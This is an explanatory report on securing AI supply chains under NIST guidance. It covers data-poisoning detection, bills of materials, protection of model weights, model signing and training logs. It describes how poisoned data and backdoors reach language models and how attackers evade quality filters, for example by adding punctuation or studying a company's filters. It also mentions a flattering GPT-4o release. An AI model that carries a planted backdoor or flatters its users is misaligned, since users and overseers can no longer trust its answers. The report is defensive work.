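Booth and colleagues expect organisations to "adapt, customize, and omit items as necessary", and describe the profile as a starting point for risk-based decisions, "not a checklist to follow". BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, urged NIST to keep this flexibility.

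Some omissions are unavoidable. A developer who publishes a model's weights has no reason to monitor their confidentiality, and PS.1.3 limits that advice to closed models. A start-up that fine-tunes a small model can't afford everything that a frontier developer can. But an organisation could also leave out whatever is expensive and still claim to follow the profile. As a partial safeguard, the SSDF suggests that organisations record the reasons for any exceptions to their security requirements and review them periodically, and a customer could ask to see that record.

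IBM wanted the profile to distinguish the responsibilities of model providers, those who build systems on the models, and those who acquire the systems (Livesay, 2024, *IBM to NIST*). Under the final version, these parties may share responsibility and can agree on how to divide it, but the profile's table doesn't assign tasks to any of them. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model must therefore work out for itself which of a model producer's tasks it has taken on.

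Differences between the draft and the final version suggest that some comments had an effect. BSA asked NIST to revise its advice to track and verify the provenance of all training data, and the final version added "when known". BSA also asked for changes to the advice on returning to earlier models. The draft told developers to be prepared to do so, while the final version tells them to set criteria and processes for deciding when, which is more flexible but also more work. In the online post *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents*, someone suggested that developers document why they chose a model and its settings, and asked whether NIST took such comments into account. The final version recommends documenting the choice of model but not the settings. Other respondents may have made the same requests, so it is unclear whose comments led to the changes.

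### What version 1.2 of the SSDF changes

NIST published a draft of SSDF 1.2 in December 2025, after an executive order called for updated guidance on developing and delivering software securely and reliably. The draft adds two practices and seven tasks, and NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026.

PO.6 is about continuous improvement. Its three tasks are to update development environments as threats and tools change, to look for new ways to avoid software errors, and to improve how the organisation responds to vulnerabilities. The third task includes revisiting old decisions, such as a choice not to release a fix.

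PS.4 is about reliable updates, and has four tasks:

- PS.4.1: test every release thoroughly
- PS.4.2: release updates in stages, for example to a small group of customers first
- PS.4.3: provide a dependable way to roll an update back
- PS.4.4: keep the system that delivers updates reliable

The draft of version 1.2 does not incorporate the AI profile. PS.1 still covers only code, and the reference list omits the profile. A developer who used version 1.2 alone would find no task for protecting training data or weights.

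The profile builds on version 1.1 and has no priorities or AI-specific advice for the seven new tasks. This gap matters most for PS.4. A staged release is useful for any software, but it helps more when a developer trains on user ratings. If only 1% of users get a faulty model at first, they produce far fewer ratings of its answers than all users would, so less bad data can reach the next round of training. PS.4.3 would also strengthen the case for archiving old releases, which the profile ranks Low.

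PS.4 encourages suppliers to let customers control updates, which fits some models poorly. Someone who downloads a model can keep the old version indefinitely, but a customer who uses a model over the internet loses the old version when the supplier switches it off. The draft also warns against unauthorised rollbacks to versions with known weaknesses. An older model may be easier to trick into giving dangerous answers, so a rollback that fixes one problem can bring back another.

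Nearly everything the profile takes from version 1.1 still applies under version 1.2, which removes none of the 42 existing tasks and rewords only two. An organisation using both the profile and version 1.2 would have 55 tasks and would need to set its own priorities for seven of them.

The exception is the number PW.3. In the first version of the SSDF, PW.3 covered checking software from outside suppliers. NIST later moved those tasks elsewhere and retired the number, and the draft of version 1.2 still lists PW.3 as moved. The AI profile, however, uses PW.3 for the integrity of training data. This reuse may already have caused a mistake. P-SSCRM's *SSDF-AI NIST Secure Software Development Practices for Gen AI version 1.1*, which maps the profile to a framework for managing supply-chain risk, puts PW.3.1, PW.3.2 and PW.3.3 under security terms in contracts, which fits the old practice but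 has little to do with checking data for poisoning. A contract that requires a supplier to carry out PW.3.1 should therefore name the AI profile as well as the number.

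## Checking the integrity and provenance of training data

Before training a model, a developer needs to know whether the data have changed since someone recorded them (integrity), where they came from and what people did to them (provenance), and whether training on them would do harm (content). Each needs its own check because a dataset can pass any two and fail the third.

| Dataset | Unchanged? | Origin known? | Safe to train on? |
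|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed encyclopedia in which a failing disk has garbled a few characters | No | Yes | Yes |
| A folder of recipes that a former employee left behind, which staff have since read through and nobody has edited | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ratings from the coin-flip attack of Hillel and colleagues, stored in the company's own logs | Yes | Yes | No |

The ratings are the most dangerous of the three, because checking that the log is unedited and the account is known does not establish that the sender was honest.

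### The data tasks step by step

Booth and colleagues spread these checks over PS.1.2 (protecting stored data), PW.3.1 (examining data before use) and PW.3.2 (tracking provenance). They don't put the work in order, but a developer could do it like this:

1. Restrict and log write access (PS.1.2). Only the programs that collect and clean data, and a few people, can change the files. The training program can only read them.
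2. Record the source and date of each file (PW.3.2). For a web page, that means the address and time of download. For user ratings, it means the account and the version of the model that wrote the answers.
3. Hash each file when it arrives (PS.1.2). The hashes go into a list called a manifest.
4. Sign the manifest, so that an intruder who alters a file can't simply replace its hash as well.
5. Screen the content (PW.3.1). Booth and colleagues list anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking among the possible methods, and suggest that people look at the data too.
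6. Mark the data whose origin is unknown (PW.3.2).
7. Verify the signature and the hashes again just before training (PW.3.1).

Filtering documents out of a file during cleaning changes the file's hash, so the developer needs a new manifest entry that identifies the original file and the program that cleaned it. Without that entry, the developer can't distinguish approved cleaning from tampering at the final check. Booth and colleagues also suggest keeping the data, because staff who investigate a faulty model may need to see what it was trained on.

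Task PW.3.3 is to include examples of attacks in the training and test data, which means the developer has to exempt these examples from the poison filter. An intruder could put poison in an exempt folder, so it is safer to exempt only files whose hashes match approved entries in the manifest. The developer should also keep the test examples apart from the training examples, since a model may do well on attacks it has already seen and still fail on new ones.

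### A manifest of three files

Suppose a developer approves three files on 10 March and starts training on 20 March. (The hashes here are invented and shortened.)

| File | Source | Hash on 10 March | Hash on 20 March | Is it poisoned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| encyclopedia.txt | Licensed from the publisher | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | No |
| forum.txt | Downloaded from a web forum | b93a… | 05df… | Yes, by an intruder on 12 March |
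| questions.txt | Unknown | e248… | e248… | Yes, before the developer obtained it |

The check flags forum.txt, and the training program stops. The hash doesn't show which posts the intruder added, so the developer compares the file with an archived copy and looks up who had write access on 12 March. A hash for each document would identify the altered posts. Hashes for three billion documents, at 32 bytes each, would take up 96 gigabytes, much less than the documents themselves.

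The manifest's signature does not protect against an intruder who has the signing key, so nobody who can edit the data should be able to use that key. If the developer checks the files hours before training starts, an intruder can change them in between, so the training program should verify each file as it loads it.

The check misses questions.txt because the file was already poisoned on 10 March. The only warning is the word "unknown" in the source column, which is a reason to screen the file more strictly or leave it out.

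### How well screening finds poison

A screening method's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean examples it flags. A program that flags 5% of examples at random has a rate of 5% for both, so a useful method must have a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate.

Anomaly detectors look for examples unlike the rest. One common type flags text that is hard to predict (high perplexity). *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this on poisoned examples disguised as practice material for benchmarks, the standard tests of a model's ability. The filter did worse than chance because the poisoned questions were easier to predict than the clean ones. A second method ranked examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted the answers. Nearly all the poisoned examples ranked below the clean ones, so removing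 the lowest-ranked examples instead of the highest-ranked would have worked very well. But a developer doesn't know in advance which end of the ranking to remove, since the gibberish in the 250-document experiment would have been near the top.

Asking a language model to judge each example has not solved the problem either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on fine-tuning examples from outside contributors. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The poisoned examples contained nothing harmful or garbled and looked like ordinary, on-topic contributions.

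Developers of large models already run filters that remove low-quality text, and these might remove poisoned data by accident. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anti-AI in the Wild* with the output of Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data. About two thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. They passed the filters used for StarCoder2, an open coding model, almost as often as real code.

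The same study tested "tarpits", which trap data-collecting programs in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text survived filtering, but adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised this to 91.9%. Many filters check the form of a text, such as its punctuation and length, which an attacker can fix without changing the content.

When Graf and colleagues simulated planted comments, the filters removed nearly as many pages with ordinary comments as pages with planted ones, so they were mostly rejecting that kind of page, regardless of who wrote the comments. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed the fixed rules, 40.4% the language filters and 47.1% the quality classifier.

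| Filter | Poisoned material removed or flagged | Clean material removed or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, benchmark questions | 2.8% of one set, none of another | Up to 5% |
| StarCoder2 filters, code | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Web filters, pages with comments | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| Detector by Liang and colleagues, messages inserted at random points | 87% | About 14% |

Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, had no effect on the planted comments. It should stop someone who posts the same text thousands of times, but an attacker can easily use a language model to write thousands of different versions.

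Some poisoned data is easy to filter out. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked all the poisoned documents as low quality. Nobody had tried to make those documents look natural, so the result mainly shows that filters stop careless attackers.

Filtering also works better when the developer knows what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter for text about biological threats. A classifier examined only the documents that contained more than two terms from a word list, and the other 91.58% of the pretraining data needed no further check. This keeps the amount of computation low even for hundreds of millions of documents. The developer could write the list because they had chosen the subject, but they couldn't write one for a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

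### Why a few hundred documents are hard to find

Even a very good detector would struggle to pick out poison in pretraining data, because clean documents vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose 250 of three billion documents are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them, which is 225. The number of false alarms depends on the clean documents:

| False-alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Poisoned share of flagged documents |
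|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 million | 1 in 133,000 |
| 0.01% | 300,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.0001% | 3,000 | 1 in 14 |

At one minute per document, one person would need about 250 working years to read 30 million documents and two and a half to read 300,000. The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million for a few people to read the flagged documents in a week or two, and none of the filters tested here comes anywhere near that rate.

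A developer doesn't have to read the flagged documents, however. Discarding all of them at the 1% rate would cost 1% of the clean data and leave 25 poisoned documents. To get 250 past this filter, an attacker would have to plant 2,500. In general, with a detection rate of d, the attacker must plant

documents planted = documents needed / (1 − d)

At the perplexity filter's 2.8% detection rate, 257 poisoned documents would be enough for the attack. So the low share of poison makes it hard to tell whether an attack took place, but a good filter can still weaken the attack. The difficulty is getting a high detection rate against someone who is trying to evade the filter.

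The 1% figure doesn't show which clean examples automatic discarding removes. An anomaly detector is more likely to wrongly flag unusual writing, such as dialect, poetry or text in rare languages, and discarding it makes the data less varied. PW.3.1 also includes checking for a lack of variety, so strict filtering for poison can make that part of the task harder. Combining several signals may not prevent this. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for images and captions, reports that the filter still flagged some clean examples when several signals had to agree.

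Flagged examples are easier to review in fine-tuning. If 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a detector with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 poisoned examples and 99 clean ones, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. But the perplexity filter and the language-model judge did badly on this kind of data, so developers would need a better detector to get these results.

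### The joint guidance of May 2025

Government agencies have since given more detailed advice than Booth and colleagues. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. They wrote it mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), names defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

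The guidance has ten general practices, including encryption, access control and secure deletion. Its advice on integrity is the most specific. The agencies recommend that the original data carry a signature and that whoever changes the data sign the new version. Where feasible, the records should be in a database that people can add to but not edit. The developer should verify the database's certificate at every training run. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

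The agencies also want user feedback to meet the same security standards as other training data, although digitally signing a rating doesn't ensure that it is honest.

For data from the web, the advice depends on how people assemble the dataset:

| Type of dataset | How an attacker gets in | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| A list of web addresses | Buys an expired domain and changes its content | Publish a hash with each address, and discard downloads that don't match |
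| Periodic snapshots, as with Wikipedia | Edits a page just before the snapshot | Copy pages in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them |
| A general web crawl | Posts text anywhere | Trust only what many separate websites agree on |

The advice for general web crawls is the weakest. An attacker who can post comments automatically can make many websites appear to agree. Requiring agreement between websites would also remove facts that appear on only one or two sites, which are often the most valuable. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data avoid using it for now. They describe filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and don't prescribe a method.

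Two other pieces of advice are hard to reconcile with the experiments. The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned documents an attack needed. The agencies also treat gradual changes in a model as a likely sign of natural drift and abrupt ones as a likely sign of an attack, but an attack that builds up through a closed loop can look gradual too.

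### AI bills of materials

A manifest helps the developer who made it, but customers also need to know what went into a model. Software companies use a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, every company that has the list can check whether its products are affected. An AI bill of materials extends the list to datasets and models, so customers can check whether a model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

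The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for such lists in May 2026. They fall into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Each dataset has ten elements:

- name, identifier and licence
- description (what the developer used it for) and content
- hash
- provenance, including how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and how they made any synthetic data
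- statistical properties
- sensitivity, such as whether it contains personal data
- dependencies, meaning the software used to make it and any dataset it derives from

These elements cover integrity and provenance better than they cover content. A supplier lists the steps it took to clean the data, but not how much poisoned data those steps catch. A single hash for a whole dataset shows that something changed, but not what. The elements for the whole system do include how it uses data, such as whether user data go towards improving the model, which could help a customer spot a closed loop.

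The elements are voluntary, and the G7 group notes that a list alone is not enough to secure a supply chain. Companies also need tools that compare the list with reports of known problems.

The general baseline for software covers data in much less detail. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with 17 partner agencies, replaces a list from 2021. New elements include a hash for each component and the signature of whoever wrote the SBOM. CISA and its partners apply the baseline to AI software but add no AI-specific elements and instead refer readers to the G7 list. An SBOM may leave out files that aren't code, so a supplier could meet the baseline without mentioning its training data.

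The baseline improves how suppliers report gaps. The 2021 version could leave it unclear whether a supplier didn't know something or had chosen not to disclose it, and suppliers should now state which. A customer can then respond differently to a developer who doesn't know where a dataset came from than to one who knows but won't say.

### Two systems that produce the records

A supplier can lie on an AI bill of materials that it fills in by hand. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that avoids this by having an independent platform train the model and generate the bill of materials. The developer uploads the data, a starting model and the training settings, but can't run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's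 public key can check it later.

Producing the list took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, however long the training lasted. That was 2.9% of the total time for the shortest runs, which took about 13 seconds, and 0.17% for the longest, which took almost four minutes. The list also took up little storage compared with the model. These were small jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and the timing test varied the number of passes through the data, not the amount of data. Hashing takes longer for larger datasets, so it would take more than half a second for the tens of terabytes of text in a large pretraining run.

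The prototype's main drawback is its limited flexibility. It handles only classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) with one software library, TensorFlow, and a frontier developer would need to run its own code to train a language model. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that the prototype would not detect poisoned data in a valid format.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) covers more of a model's life but relies on developers and suppliers to sign their own parts. It has separate signed records, linked to each other, for datasets, training code, weights, settings and the code that runs the finished model. Someone can follow the links from a deployed model back to its data, or use them to find which models a flaw in a library used in training may affect. Safronov and colleagues report no measurements of the system's running time or storage.

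The TAIBOM paper lists detecting data poisoning as one use of TAIBOM, but the method compares hashes and versions, so it would catch forum.txt in the manifest example and miss questions.txt. The paper cautions that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure", because the whole chain depends on honest suppliers and safe signing keys. It leaves for later work how to withdraw a signature when a dataset turns out to be poisoned.

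For petabyte-scale datasets, Safronov and colleagues suggest hashing only a sample of the blocks. This saves time but gives weak protection against small changes. A developer who checks 1% of the blocks has a 99% chance of missing an intruder's change to a single block, which can hold hundreds of poisoned documents. Hashing every block can be practical. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor core would need almost 12 days to hash a petabyte, but a hundred cores could do it in under three hours if the storage could supply the data fast enough.

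### Does provenance make sense for web data?

One objection to PW.3.2 is that nobody can establish the provenance of data from the open web. The NSA and its partners concede much of this. A general crawl has no trusted curator and no original version to hash. A web address doesn't identify the author, since a domain can change hands and strangers can comment on a reputable site. If a developer has to mark nearly all its pretraining data as "author unknown", the mark doesn't help the developer decide which data to keep.

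Booth and colleagues accept that verification isn't always possible, but maintain that tracking provenance where possible, and noting where it is unknown, still helps security. They don't explain how, but a recent investigation suggests an answer. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, the public web archive, for three web addresses where Reddit users had said they were running tarpits or poisoning services. They found 564 distinct documents from those addresses, and also found one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. Because the archive had recorded where each page came from, they could find the bad text by its source without having to recognise it by its content.

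Provenance records are therefore more useful for tracing known poison than for spotting new poison. A developer who learns of a bad source can remove everything from it before the next training run, including pages that passed the developer's filters. This requires only each page's address and download date, not its author's identity. Poisoned comments are harder to trace because they are spread over thousands of ordinary sites.

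A provenance record can't repair a model that has already learned from bad data, and it doesn't help until someone identifies the source. It can still guide decisions before training if the developer treats data of unknown origin differently in pretraining and fine-tuning. Refusing all pretraining data by unknown authors would leave too little text, but refusing fine-tuning data of unknown origin is realistic because the datasets are much smaller. It also matters more in fine-tuning, where a few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to compromise the model.

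## Controlling access to weights and proving they are unchanged

A model trained on clean data is still vulnerable if someone can copy or replace its weights. Some defences help prevent copying or changes, but not both.

### Secrecy and integrity

Stealing the weights breaches their secrecy, and tampering with them breaches their integrity. An intruder may be able to do one without the other, for example by overwriting a file they can't read.

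A closed model needs both access control and integrity protection, while a published open-weight model needs only integrity protection, since anyone may read its weights. Before release, an open-weight model also needs both, because its developer may still decide not to publish it after seeing the results of safety tests. After release, the developer must still keep the signing key secret, because anyone who steals it can pass off an altered copy as the original.

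Limiting network traffic can hinder the theft of weights much more than it hinders tampering. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication (SP 800-239), suggests such limits for some high-security data centres. At one megabyte per second, copying out the 140-gigabyte weights of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 39 hours, which gives staff time to notice. At the same speed, an intruder could send in the 66 megabytes of altered parameters from the BadEngram attack in just over a minute.

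| Control | Does it help against theft? | Does it help against tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting who can read the weights | Yes | No |
| Limiting who can write to them | No | Yes |
| Limiting outgoing traffic | Yes | No |
| Encrypting the file | Yes | Only if the method also detects changes |
| Hashes and signatures | No | They reveal it but don't prevent it |
| Approval by several people | Yes, if copying needs approval | Yes, if changes need approval |
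| Spare copies | No, each is another target | Yes, for comparison and recovery |

Spare copies of a model's weights help a developer detect and repair tampering, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, advises developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely guarded systems. A developer can still detect tampering by storing a hash of the weights file elsewhere, since a thief can't reconstruct the weights from a 32-byte hash. But a hash can't restore a damaged file, so the developer also needs at least one well-guarded backup.

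Integrity sometimes depends on secrecy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which Chinese intelligence officers steal the logins of several engineers at an AI company. They study how the company's data filters work, then fill public code repositories with poisoned data that the filters will miss. Preparing the attack requires only read access to the filters, so the officers change nothing inside the company.

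Banerjee and Aarne argue that government and industry pay too little attention to integrity. Companies already work on keeping models available because they lose money when a service goes down, and RAND's work has given them a framework for preventing theft. Integrity had no equivalent framework when Banerjee and Aarne wrote. They consider data poisoning the main danger and give lower priority to other ways of compromising a model's integrity, which would include editing a finished weights file. On that view, restricting access to the weights matters less for integrity than checking the data.

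### Least privilege and indirect access

PS.1.1 originally covered only code, but the AI profile by Booth and colleagues extends it to models, weights, reward models and the pipelines that train them. Access to all of these should follow the principle of least privilege, under which each person, tool or service gets only the access its job requires. For example, an evaluation program should be able to run a model but not change it, and a training program should be able to save new checkpoints but not overwrite old ones. PS.1.3 applies the same principle to configuration parameters and to the services that developers use.

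The model registry, a catalogue that other programs use to find which version to load, is easy to overlook. An intruder who can edit the registry can switch a product to a different model without altering the approved weights, so their hash will still match. Booth and colleagues cover registries under another task, PO.5.1, which includes limiting access to them and monitoring changes.

PS.1.1 recommends indirect access to weights, which stops an engineer, or someone with the engineer's password, from copying the weights to a laptop but doesn't prevent misuse of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that programs use, and had run models outside their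 assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. The contractors had only the indirect access that Booth and colleagues recommend, so least privilege has to apply to API keys as well as files. A key for labelling work should open only the models that the work requires.

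Customers of a fine-tuning service can also change weights indirectly, which is how Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The damage is limited if the service writes to a separate copy for each customer and can't alter the original.

### Keeping data, weights and reward models apart

Storing weights, training data and reward models separately, as Booth and colleagues recommend, is useful only if each program's permissions are separate too. One reasonable arrangement is:

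| Program | Training data | Main model's weights | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and cleaning | Write | None | None |
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Read | Read old, add new | None |
| Reward-model training | Read | Read | Add new |
| Reinforcement learning | Read | Read old, add new | Read |
| Service that answers users | None | Read | None |

If training data and weights share a store, an intruder with one stolen login can plant a backdoor in the weights and poison the data so that it produces the same backdoor. Retraining the model on that data would then bring the backdoor back. If the stores are separate, an intruder who gets into one leaves the other intact. The developer can then retrain from the data if the weights were altered, or go back to an existing model if the data was poisoned.

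Keeping the reward model separate from the main model protects the developer's means of judging answers. An intruder with access to both could make the main model give bad answers and the reward model score them highly, so that further training would reinforce the sabotage. If the intruder can alter only the main model, the unaltered reward model may still give the bad answers low scores.

Access to the reward model also needs to be separate from access to the data, including the human comparisons held back from training. The developer can test the reward model on these comparisons, and if someone has altered only the model, its scores may match people's choices less often. An intruder who can also edit the comparisons can hide the mismatch.

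None of these separations stops corruption that passes through a legitimate training job. If an intruder poisons the data, the pretraining program will use its normal permissions to read that data and write corrupted weights. Reinforcement learning similarly transfers the faults of an altered reward model to the main model. Tampering can also spread from a model to the data, because the model's answers are used in later training. Separation still helps, because an attacker who can reach only the data has to get poisoned examples past the filters and wait for the next training run.

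If the intruder takes over the training job, the permissions in the table limit the damage. The job can save a sabotaged checkpoint, but it can't change the data or any earlier checkpoint. This separation is harder to keep in reinforcement learning because developers sometimes reuse the answers it generates as fine-tuning examples, as OpenAI did with the answers about goblins. The job then needs permission to write both data and weights. It would be safer for the job to put its answers in a holding area, where another program screens them before they enter the dataset.

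Storing the files in three places achieves little if one administrator account controls all three, so the developer also has to divide the power to grant permissions.

### Encryption, approval and special hardware

PS.1.3 suggests extra protection in proportion to the risk, including encryption, approval by several people, and air-gapped systems, which have no network connection.

Encryption hides the weights from anyone without the key, but some methods don't protect them from changes. In counter mode, a common method, the program combines each bit of the file with a secret bit using XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match:

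encrypted bit = original bit XOR secret bit

Flipping an encrypted bit therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted file. An intruder who knows the layout of the file but not the key could flip the highest exponent bit of a weight, the change that ruined image classifiers in the GPUHammer experiment. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a short tag computed with the key. If anyone changes the encrypted file, the tag no longer matches and the program rejects the file. But an intruder could replace the file with an older encrypted version that has its own valid tag, so the developer also needs a protected record of which version is current.

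Requiring two people to approve a change prevents a single dishonest employee, or someone with a single stolen login, from making it alone. Approvers can't judge a 70-billion-parameter model by reading its weights, so the request form should identify the training job and its data, and give the hash of the checkpoint that passed evaluation. The approvers can then confirm that the file awaiting release has the same hash. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval before a model goes into production, partly because staff can release the wrong version by accident.

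A program normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, which leaves them exposed in memory. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps the weights encrypted and isolated during use, even from the operating system and the data centre's operators. It protects whatever file the program loads, including an altered one, so the program still has to check the file's hash or signature before using it.

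Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance. A proposed "secure weight module", specialised tamper-resistant hardware that would protect weights against theft or misuse, came eighth. The tamper resistance applies to the hardware, and the module's stated purpose is closer to keeping weights secret than to keeping them unchanged. To do both, the module would have to reject any new weights without a valid signature.

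Guo and Tomlinson's draft, published in July 2026, covers the computers in an AI data centre but not the building or the staff. It describes threats and gives basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines. File permissions do not protect against some of these threats. For example, servers contain a small management processor that works independently of the operating system, and an attacker who takes over this processor can change how the machine starts up. Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware that verifies each layer of software before running it.

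### How model signing works

PS.2.1 covers what customers need to check a model. Booth and colleagues recommend supplying hashes or signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, and signatures for later changes.

Until recently, developers had no common format for signing a model made up of many files. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present one from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Signing and checking a model works like this:

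1. The developer's signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including weights, configuration and tokenizer. It can include datasets too.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list.
3. It signs the whole list with a private key.
4. The developer publishes the signature file beside the model, whose own files don't change.
5. The user's program checks that the signature on the list is valid and comes from the expected signer.
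6. The program hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.

*model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for a tool that uses the format, gives the two checks in this order. The program should also reject any file that is not on the list. Otherwise, an attacker could add a malicious loading script without changing anything the developer signed.

The signature covers the whole folder, so it helps against attackers like those who hid instructions in chat templates in November 2026. If they had altered a signed model's template, the hash would no longer have matched, even with the weights unchanged.

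The signer may be a person, a company or an automated training job. Developers can manage their own keys, but losing control of a long-lived key is dangerous. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore, describes an alternative. The training job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature and certificate, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires.

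The log also helps a company catch an employee who signs an unapproved model in its name. It doesn't block the signature, so the company has to watch the log for unauthorised entries.

Users have to know whose signature to expect. Mithril Security could have produced a valid signature for PoisonGPT under the lookalike account name it used. Sigstore's tool therefore requires the user to enter the expected identity, but this check doesn't protect a user who copies the identity from the impostor's page.

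There is little evidence of how widely developers use the format. NVIDIA says it uses the format to sign each model version, and HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, are adopting it. NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and Google all helped to develop the format. Their reports don't show how many users check a signature before running a model.

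### Provenance before behaviour

According to Help Net Security, an October 2026 paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior" when they use open-weight models. Companies should first use a signature to confirm that the file they received is the one the publisher released, and only then test how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an open risk.

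A model can pass every test and still have a backdoor. But if the file matches a genuine signature and the signer's key is safe, nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it. Verifying the file before testing the model also saves work, because verification takes minutes and testing can take days.

The publisher's test results apply only to the model it tested, so a customer also needs to check that the downloaded file is that model before relying on the results.

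| | Tests passed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from the expected publisher | The file is genuine, but may have flaws that the tests missed | The publisher's own model has a problem |
| Missing or invalid signature | The file may be an altered copy that behaves well in tests | Don't use it, but the fault may not be the publisher's |

A valid signature is not evidence that a model is safe. The publisher may be dishonest, or may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data. Sigstore's developers want training software to sign a model automatically whenever a program saves it. This would make signing routine, but the software would also sign poisoned models. The flattering version of GPT-4o was the model OpenAI meant to release, so a signature on it would have been valid.

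An organisation that changes a model, like the hospital that fine-tuned the one it downloaded, has to sign the new version and give new test results to anyone who receives it.

### Recording each step of training

A signature added after training doesn't show how the weights were produced. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can secretly alter, along with records of what data a developer used and where it came from. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to be able to trace data from its arrival to its effect on the weights, without slowing training down. The most thorough record would cover every update to the weights.

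One way to make the record hard to falsify is to link its entries:

entry(t) = Hash(entry(t − 1), hash of weights after step t, hash of the data used in step t)

Changing one entry changes every later one. If the developer regularly sends the newest entry to an outside organisation, an intruder can't alter earlier entries without causing a mismatch with that organisation's copy.

The storage cost depends on whether the developer keeps the weights themselves or only their hashes. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model trains for a million steps, and each step uses 4,000 pieces of text with an eight-byte identifier each:

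| What the developer keeps | Storage | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after every step | 140 petabytes | Examining any single update |
| Weights after every 1,000 steps | 140 terabytes | Rerunning a suspicious stretch |
| Identifiers of the text used in every step | 32 gigabytes | Finding when the model trained on a given document |
| A hash of the weights after every step | 32 megabytes | Confirming that a saved checkpoint came from this run |

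At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing every version of the weights would cost $2.8 million a month, compared with $2,800 for one version in every thousand. It makes sense to keep all the hashes and identifiers but only occasional checkpoints, because rerunning the 1,000 steps between checkpoints takes only 0.1% of the original computation. To rerun them faithfully, the developer must also save the running averages that the training program keeps for each weight, which can multiply the storage several times. Even then, storage would cost little compared with training the model.

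A processor core that hashes one gigabyte per second would need 140 seconds for each version of the weights. But large training runs spread the weights over many machines, and a thousand cores could hash them in about 0.14 seconds.

Even a faithful rerun of training often gives slightly different weights, so the hashes won't match. The developer has to decide how much difference to accept, and an attacker could try to keep a change within that margin.

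Guo and Tomlinson also describe silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error, and the training program stores the result. This is a hard case for the definition of integrity because the weights are wrong even though nobody has tampered with them. They haven't changed since the program computed their hash, so every later integrity check will pass. Rerunning the step on another chip could reveal the error.

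A complete log doesn't prevent poisoning either, but once someone identifies a poisoned document, the developer can use the log to find the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on that document.

### RAND's security levels

In its 2024 study, RAND identified 38 ways of attacking a model's weights and set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance.

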